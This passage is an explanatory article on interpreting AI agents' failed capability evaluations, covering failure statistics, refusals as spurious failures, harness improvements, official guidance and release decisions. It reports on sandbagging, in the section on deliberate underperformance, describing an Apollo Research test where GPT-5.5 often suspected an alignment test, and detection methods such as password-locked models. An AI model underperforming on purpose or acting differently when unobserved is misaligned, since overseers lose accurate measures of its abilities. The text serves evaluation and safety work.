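Only four of the ten failures are informative about the skill being tested, and they rule out only a success rate above about 53%. If the six repeated runs also fail because of the statistical method, the evaluator again has ten informative failures and can rule out a success rate above 26%.

METR treats ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. Refusals still matter when an evaluation measures what ordinary customers can do with the model, since customers would get the same refusals. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to say whether the model's safeguards were on.

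When several runs fail in the same way, the task may be at fault. For example, the study may never state its statistical method, and the grader may have rejected a reasonable choice by the agent. The evaluator can check whether the agent has access to the information it needs and whether the grader accepts a solution known to be correct.

The model may also be running badly. The Network warns that a provider may offer a shorter context window than the developer does, or a version of the model that computes with lower precision. Evaluators can detect some of these problems by comparing a few results with published scores for the same model.

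#### Checking for deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if it recognises the test and expects a high score to lead to restrictions. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, in which high scores might have led to retraining that removed GPT-5.5's knowledge, or blocked the model's release.

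GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly, which suggests that it did not underperform on this test. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in versions without the threat. A model that recognises such tests might behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

Redwood Research suggests looking for unusual patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, or falls below the trend of earlier models. A model that underperforms on only a few tasks will stand out. If it underperforms on many, developers are more likely to train the behaviour away by accident. This check is weaker where nobody knows what level of performance to expect.

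Evaluators can also train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. This may fail if the model underperforms only on the tasks in the final test. METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators who can't uncover that ability should be less confident about other negative results.

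#### An easier task of the same length

Next, the evaluator gives the agent an equally long task without the difficult part. Here, the instructions could name the statistical method and leave the other 200 or so steps unchanged. If the agent now succeeds in most runs, the harness can support a task of this length, and choosing the method was probably the obstacle. If the agent still fails, the evaluator has learned little about the agent's knowledge of statistics.

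The success rate on the easier task also affects what the ten failures show. Suppose the agent completes the easier task 90% of the time, and choosing the method doesn't affect its chance of completing the other steps. Since its success rate on the original task is at most about 26%, it chooses the right method at most about 29% of the time (0.26/0.9). If it completes the easier task only 30% of the time, that limit rises to about 86%.

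If a stronger model completes the original task in the same harness, that would also show that the task is solvable there. But the stronger model might depend less on the harness than the model under test does.

#### Restoring missing functions

If the harness lacks useful functions, the evaluator adds them one at a time, for example retained reasoning, then compaction, then clearer error messages. A valid success after any of these changes would refute the claim that the model can't do the task. Showing that the change caused the success would require several runs before and after it.

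The evaluator should also try all the functions together, in case the agent needs two of them at once.

Reporting the best score from many setups can overstate an agent's capability. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 30% in each of five harnesses. With ten runs in each, the best of the five scores will average about 47%. The Network therefore advises evaluators to develop the setup on one set of tasks and measure the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using a few tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for development, and the rest for the final test.

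Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can also stop looking for a better harness once they meet two conditions. They must fix all the spurious failures they find. They must then either deal with every other major type of failure, or deal with the five most important types and find that new ones keep appearing. The limit of five is a practical choice to keep the search from going on forever, and has no theoretical basis.

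#### Wording the finding

If the agent still fails after these steps, the evaluator could report:

> The model failed all ten valid runs in a harness with retained reasoning, compaction and retries, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Its progress did not increase between 20 and 50 million tokens. It chose the wrong statistical method each time, but completed the task in nine of ten runs when the instructions named the correct one. We found no evidence of refusals, a broken task or deliberate underperformance. For this task and setup, the results are consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%.

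Saying that the model failed to reproduce a particular study with a particular harness is much more informative than saying that it can't reproduce published research. The narrower claim also allows that the model might succeed with a better harness or on another study. A broader claim would need tests on many different studies, since one task may happen to require the statistical method the model is weakest at.

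### What official guidance covers

In its July 2026 guide, the Network covers much of the preparation for a test. It advises evaluators to record every setting they try, begin with small runs, keep complete logs, read the transcripts of failed runs, and score every model the same way even when prompts and settings differ.

The guide does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator whose agent scores 0 out of 10 can use it to look for faults in the test, but not to decide what to conclude if there are none. One of the documents it recommends for agent tests is NIST AI 800-2, a US government draft.

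The draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as voluntary guidance on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* lists four aims in the draft's advice on test design: comparability, relevance to real use, cost control, and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These aims can conflict, since the best setup for one model may make the comparison with another less fair.

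The draft also tells evaluators to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers want it to require several runs per task as well. Repeated runs would show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time or different ones, and only failing the same tasks each time supports a claim that it can't do them.

In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system adds to what people can do with existing resources like an internet search. They are useful for claims about particular users, because a person may supply a plan the system lacks or notice an error that the harness does not report.

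METR's 2024 guidelines predate the Network's guide and are more specific about failed runs. They specify which failures to fix and which to leave in the score, and call for a safety margin in case later work draws out more ability. METR presented them as informed guesses and had not yet used the full method in an evaluation.

### The cost of missing a capability

If a company uses a test to decide whether to release a model and the test misses a capability, the company may leave out protections it would otherwise have added. Users may then uncover the capability by finding a better harness or paying for more attempts. METR adds that somebody might steal the model or train it further, so its performance at the time of the test may not be the limit that matters.

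Exaggerating a capability has costs too. The company may delay a harmless model or restrict uses that would have benefited people. Whether to release the model after a failed test depends on both kinds of error. Let *p* be the remaining probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *L* the loss from releasing such a model without restrictions, and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one. If restrictions would prevent the loss, releasing without them has the lower expected cost when

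*pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the earlier example, a failure in the weak harness left a 15% chance that the model had the capability. Unrestricted release then makes sense only if the possible loss is less than about six times the loss from unnecessary restrictions. After a failure in the strong harness, that limit rises to 40 times. A better test can therefore be very valuable when the possible harm is severe, even if the model fails it too.

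The uncertainty in a result matters for the same reason. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement with respect to automated AI research and to models that copy themselves and escape control. Its best estimate of the model's time horizon was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Anyone who relies on this judgement should ask whether it would still hold at 350 minutes.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken evaluation by repeating the test as harnesses improve and adding restrictions if the results change. Redwood Research recommends such repeated tests but points out that they depend on the model staying secure. Once a company has published the model's parameters, it can't withdraw the copies other people have made. A failed test therefore has to meet a higher standard before such a release, because it has to support a claim about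 harnesses that people will build later.
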